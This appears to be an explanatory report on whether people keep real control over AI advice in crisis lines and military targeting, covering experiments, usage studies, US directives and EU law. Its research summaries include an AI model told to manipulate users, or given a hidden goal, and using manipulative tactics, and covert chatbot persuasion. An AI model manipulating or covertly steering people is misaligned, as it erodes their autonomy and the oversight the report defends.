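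Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations, so experiments that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the risk to democracy. Crisis-line workers are less able to avoid an AI's influence, because an employer can require them to read its advice on every call. The covert chatbot could also influence users only when its topic came up, whereas a crisis line's AI describes possible violence all day. The small effect on political views is therefore weak evidence that hidden influence at work would be small.

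Other research has found larger, or at least clearer, effects without open pressure. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes an experiment with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. When the researchers gave the model a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, it used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of its responses and still shifted some people's beliefs. When they told it to manipulate, the figure rose to 30.3%. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict how well it persuaded people, so an assessor cannot judge an AI's influence by counting them.

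In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with an AI changed people's opinions even when it had no instructions to persuade. This conflicts with the finding that a model had no detectable effect when it only gave information, and the reason is unclear. Telling people about the influence may help them resist it. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people seldom noticed manipulative turns in a conversation, but complied less when warned at the moment it mattered.

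The comparison between 1 point and 21 points measures influence, not loss of control. Unlike people with the covert chatbot, people in the open conversation could recognise an attempt to persuade them and weigh its arguments. An organisation needs to know how many decisions its AI changes and whether staff can tell when this happens.

### When people ask the AI to decide

People can also give up control without any pressure from the AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used AI models to rate each conversation for three risks:

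- that the user would come to hold false beliefs about reality
- that the user would leave moral judgements to the AI
- that the user would leave it to take actions that depend on personal values, such as writing to a partner

Severe risks were rare. The most common was the risk of false beliefs, which was severe in 0.076% of conversations. The other two were each severe in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software.

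Evidence that the risk had become real was rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that did not fit their values. Some had sent a message the AI wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell the AI. The ratings are also approximate. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

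In the conversations with moderate or severe risks, users typically asked questions like "what should I do?" and accepted the answer. When they left actions to the AI, it most often wrote complete scripts for them and less often gave direct commands. Users seldom pushed back, and they rated these conversations more positively than average. Asking for guidance does not always mean losing control, and Sharma and colleagues count deference as harmful only if it leads people to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that conflict with their values.

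These were mostly personal matters, and a crisis-line worker has training and responsibilities that someone asking about a break-up does not have. Still, a tired worker may also type "what should I do?" A designer could have the AI first give the relevant facts from the call and ask how the worker interprets them, unless a delay would be dangerous.

Other usage data show that people seldom challenge AI models. Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟* describes a Rutgers University study of 3.9 million ChatGPT conversations. In conversations about politics, law and government, users disputed the answers 1.6% of the time and asked for evidence 0.22% of the time. These rates cannot show whether people were too trusting without a count of wrong answers.

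### Checks for control

An assessor can test for control with the steps below, ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. They do not include asking workers whether they feel in control, because in the triage experiment this feeling did not change detectably even when the AI made every decision. The steps do not show whether an organisation meets its legal oversight duties.

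1. **Find out who answers for the AI.** Ask the worker, the manager and the developer separately what the AI gets wrong and who is responsible when it does. At least one of them should know its main weaknesses and accept responsibility for their effects. If each names someone else, tracing has failed.

2. **Measure the time to judge.** Compare how long workers take to accept advice with how long the evidence takes to read. A 200-word call summary takes most people nearly a minute. If workers who have not heard the call usually accept after six seconds, they cannot be reading it. Allow time for the AI's own message too, since each claim in it needs checking.

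3. **Look for the evidence on the screen.** The worker should be able to open the call, find the words behind the recommendation, and see how the line weighs danger to the crew against danger to the caller. Usage logs can show whether workers ever open this material.

4. **Compare the cost of accepting with the cost of refusing.** If accepting takes one click while refusing takes a form and a conversation with a supervisor, a busy worker has a strong reason to accept that has nothing to do with the caller.

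5. **Record the first judgement.** Have workers choose before they see the AI's advice. If that would take too long on every call, the line could hold back the advice on a random sample of less urgent calls until the worker has chosen.

6. **Measure how often workers refuse wrong advice.** Replay past calls that include wrong recommendations, and count refusals of right advice separately. The sample also has to be large enough. If workers accept all of 30 wrong recommendations, their true refusal rate could still be as high as about 10%.

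7. **Change one fact at a time.** Give similar groups of workers two versions of a call that differ only in whether the man has a knife, then two that differ only in his district. The final decisions should usually change with the knife and stay the same across districts. This tests tracking for the worker and the AI together, and can reveal a shared mistake that agreement between them would hide.

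If workers lack the time or evidence to check the AI's advice, or find it too difficult or risky to refuse, the organisation can make a change quickly. If none of these problems exists and workers still accept wrong advice as readily as right advice, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to give them control. The organisation should then either stop using the AI for those decisions or state openly that the AI makes them, and name the manager responsible for the results.

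## What military practice and the law require of the person in charge

In an army, the commander who gives an order is responsible for the decision. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an example from a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same direction, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander, "it was my decision and my responsibility".

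Ramos thinks an AI that combined the reports and flagged contradictions might have helped that day, but opposes letting a machine decide whether to kill in close ground combat. An AI that recommends a target and presses for it, while an officer still gives the order, falls between these two uses. The officer would remain responsible for the order, even if the AI had largely determined it.

### Cadets who changed their answers twice

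*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports an experiment on how far a teammate's advice can sway future officers on a moral question. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a robot assistant with a human-like face and 21 to a human assistant.

The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (1) to the reverse (5). They first chose alone. They then read their assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and chose again. Finally, they read the opposite recommendation from the same assistant, to minimise civilian deaths, and chose a third time.

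| | Robot assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 41 | 21 |
| Changed their answer after the first recommendation | 20 (49%) | 10 (48%) |
| Of those, changed again after the second | 18 | 10 |

The median answer rose from 2 to 3 after the first recommendation and fell back to 2 after the second. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first recommendation, 16 returned to their original answer and 14 ended with a different one. The robot and the human seemed equally influential, but with groups this small the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction.

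The researchers call the second change a "moral rebound" and suggest that it protects people by returning them to their own values after an AI has swayed them. But the second recommendation also favored that change, so the cadets may have just followed advice twice. Every cadet also got the recommendations in the same order. No group received only the first recommendation and then chose again, so the study does not show whether people recover without further advice.

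The experiment has other limits. It used a single dilemma with no real lives at stake, and the advice was in writing even when it came from the robot. The cadets were about 19 years old and had studied ethical decision-making, so experienced officers might respond differently.

Neither recommendation contained new facts about the dilemma. The tracking condition for control requires a decision to respond to the reasons that matter, and many cadets changed their decisions when only the emphasis changed. That isn't necessarily a failure, because the first recommendation may have drawn attention to a total that some cadets had overlooked. It is harder to defend an outcome that depends on which recommendation an officer happens to read last.

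No more than 8% of the cadets' explanations amounted to "just following" the assistant. In most, they gave reasons such as the number of deaths or the innocence of civilians. An officer could sincerely give such reasons at an inquiry without mentioning that an AI had prompted them, so the inquiry would need a record of what the officer chose before seeing the advice.

The officer is still responsible, because they could have refused. Whoever sets the AI's priorities is also responsible, since an instruction to minimise total deaths can change what officers using the AI decide. The researchers recommend presenting competing values together, which would at least prevent the order of the messages from determining the decision.

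### Whether military training protects against wrong advice

A larger experiment suggests that cadets resist wrong advice better than civilians of the same age. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

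In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0% of the time. These rates include rounds where the AI was right. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, according to the researchers' statistical model.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that training had not made cadets more willing to accept good advice. The 45% figure is doubtful because of how the rounds were counted. They are described as rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the paper counts 516 of them for the cadets, who saw AI advice in only about 520 easy rounds. The count must therefore include many rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed. A cadet who identified a plane correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would have counted as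 rejecting correct advice.

The comparison between cadets and civilians also has limits. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become far more familiar. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds and civilians in 52%, close to guessing. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they acknowledge they cannot show that training caused it.

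The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the advisor was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' greater trust in the tested advisor as well judged, and in real work it would be, if the claim about testing were true. But in the experiment the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description was unrelated to how accurate the advice was. A supplier could get the same extra compliance by exaggerating how well it had tested its system.

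Rejecting correct advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

### Shortlists that a machine prepares

An officer can judge every recommendation carefully and still miss an option that the AI never showed. Annett and Giordano argue in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that when a machine selects and ranks the options, it has narrowed what people think they can choose by the time human review begins. They say early military uses of AI in intelligence and surveillance have demonstrated this, but they give no figures.

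The scale of the work makes the argument plausible. Kahn and colleagues describe how a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, which identifies possible targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war. The corps needed 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000 support staff. Twenty people cannot review as much as 2,000 could, so they depend on what the software shows them.

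The West Point experiment recorded people who followed wrong advice, but it could not measure this kind of error, in which people fail to act because the AI raised no alert. The switch fraction cannot measure it either, since a person cannot disagree with advice about a case they never saw.

Suppose a crisis line receives 200 messages overnight, 20 of them urgent, and its AI shows a worker the 20 that it ranks highest. If the AI leaves out two of the urgent ones, the worker can find at most 18, however carefully they read. The line could check for such omissions by also giving the worker ten messages chosen at random from the other 180. The ten would include a missed urgent message on only about 11% of nights, but over 30 such nights the chance of finding at least one would be about 97%. Finding one would show the manager that the shortlist was unsafe, though the check would still miss most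 of the urgent callers the AI left out.

Annett and Giordano propose fixed points at which a person must step in, outputs that people can inspect, and logs that others can audit. When an AI gives a person a shortlist, these measures help only if the logs also record what the AI left out.

### The case against a required human check

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, objects that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. A required check can add to the mental load of someone already under stress and so make accidents more likely. In Kahn's example, an F/A-18 fighter launches from an aircraft carrier while its flight computer sets the plane's angle. The pilot stays off the control stick, because correcting the angle by hand makes a crash more likely, but still monitors the launch and remains responsible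 for it.

The catapult example is a poor guide to decisions about whom to attack. A launch is a repeatable physical task with an agreed goal, and engineers can test the computer over many launches. But choosing a target means identifying it under uncertainty and judging how much harm to civilians is acceptable. The essay also gives no measurements of how much load a human check adds.

Kahn's objection is strongest against checks that people can't perform properly. If a crisis line required a 20-second confirmation on each of 400 calls a day, workers would spend more than two hours a day on confirmations. Callers would wait longer, and the time would be wasted if the screen gave workers nothing to judge by. The line would do better to check fewer calls and give workers the time and evidence to check them well.

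### What the American rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version instead of clearing up its ambiguities.

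More specific provisions require operators to be trained in what a system can and cannot do. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements don't limit how forcefully an AI may give advice. For example, an interface could flash "ENGAGE NOW" every five seconds and still be readily understandable.

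The directive may not cover many AI advisors. It applies only to weapon systems, which would seem to exclude planning software that only recommends targets. Where the advice is part of a weapon, the machine is allowed to point out possible targets and rank those selected, as long as the operator controls which ones to engage. The department classes such weapons as semi-autonomous and exempts them from the review by senior officials that most fully autonomous weapons need. An advisor that operators almost always follow could therefore avoid this review, because the exemption depends on who formally selects the target.

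Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human has always been "in the loop", but that phrase does not appear in the 2023 text. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The defence official also told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully.

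A presidential memo in June ordered an updated directive, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), and NOTUS gives the deadline as early September. The revision was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) described continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Designers should check whether a new directive has replaced the 2023 one. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it defines the phrase no more clearly than the directive does.

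The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage about future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that the doctrine warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human control. An international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train personnel to reduce the same risk. Both the doctrine and the declaration make the people who receive the advice responsible for reducing this risk and leave the wording of the advice to the designer.

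### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It would probably apply to a crisis line in the EU, because its list of high-risk uses includes classifying emergency calls and dispatching police or medical aid. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The table lists each thing the overseer must be able to do and a crisis-line design that could interfere with it.

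| What the overseer must be able to do | A design that could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do | Every message expresses the same certainty |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | The AI tells workers that it is more accurate than they are |
| Interpret the output correctly | "Send the police" appears without any facts from the call |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Workers need a supervisor's approval to refuse |
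| Stop the system safely | The AI dispatches the police before the worker can react |

The second and fourth rows matter most for forceful advice. Overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act emphasizes this requirement for systems that give recommendations. Overseers must also be able "to disregard, override or reverse the output" in any situation.

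Article 14 does not limit an AI system's use of commands, repetition or expressed certainty, and it sets no maximum rate of overreliance. A maker might try to comply by providing a training slide about automation bias and an override button. Whether that is enough will depend on how regulators and courts interpret the word "effectively". In Zhong and colleagues' second experiment, people saw each advisor's accuracy and still used the information badly, which is a reason to doubt that awareness alone will protect people.

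The Act specifies the human check for one use of AI, identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. The second check is most useful if the person doing it doesn't know what the first person decided.

Article 5 of the Act comes closer to limiting pressure. Since February 2025, it has banned "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An advisor that invented statistics to win an argument might break this ban if the other conditions were met. One that told a worker "You must send the police" probably would not, because the worker can see that it is an order.

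The duties in Article 14 were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses, including emergency dispatch, in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they now start on 2 August 2028. From those dates, employers will also have to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". A worker who is reprimanded for each refusal arguably lacks that authority.

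### Data-protection rules on human involvement

Data-protection law protects the caller rather than the worker. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, and the conditions are tighter for health data. Sending the police to the home of a man in distress could well count as a significant effect.

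An organisation cannot avoid this rule by having someone click "accept". European data-protection authorities advise that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Since February 2026, United Kingdom statute has similarly treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

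The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A company that only gives advice can therefore come under Article 22 if others rely heavily on that advice.

Of these rules, this one depends most directly on influence. It doesn't regulate tone, so it could cover a gently presented score that everyone follows but might not cover a blunt command that people often refuse. The court didn't set a rate of agreement above which the rule applies. A high rate would not prove that the human's role was only nominal, because people often reach the AI's answer on their own. An organisation would have a better defence if it could show that workers often refuse wrong advice.

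### What a designer has to settle without the law

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on how often an AI may repeat advice such as "send the police". The European rules depend mainly on whether the person can understand the advice and refuse it. The American directive depends mainly on whether the person can exercise judgement, but it doesn't define how much. Forceful advice can be lawful under all of these rules if people really can refuse it. If people never refuse the advice, it can cause legal trouble even when it is gentle.

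The gap is most awkward for organisations that buy an advisor. Under the AI Act, the maker designs the system and the employer assigns and supports the overseers, so a crisis line may be responsible for its workers' oversight without being able to edit the messages they see. The line should settle this in the contract, which could let it change wording, switch off repeated warnings and see logs of when workers accept or refuse advice. The contract could also require that refusing advice take no more steps than accepting it. The line should also ask for the maker's results on how often people accepted wrong advice, with the exact messages they saw. A line that signs a multi-year contract today will probably still be using the system in December 2027.
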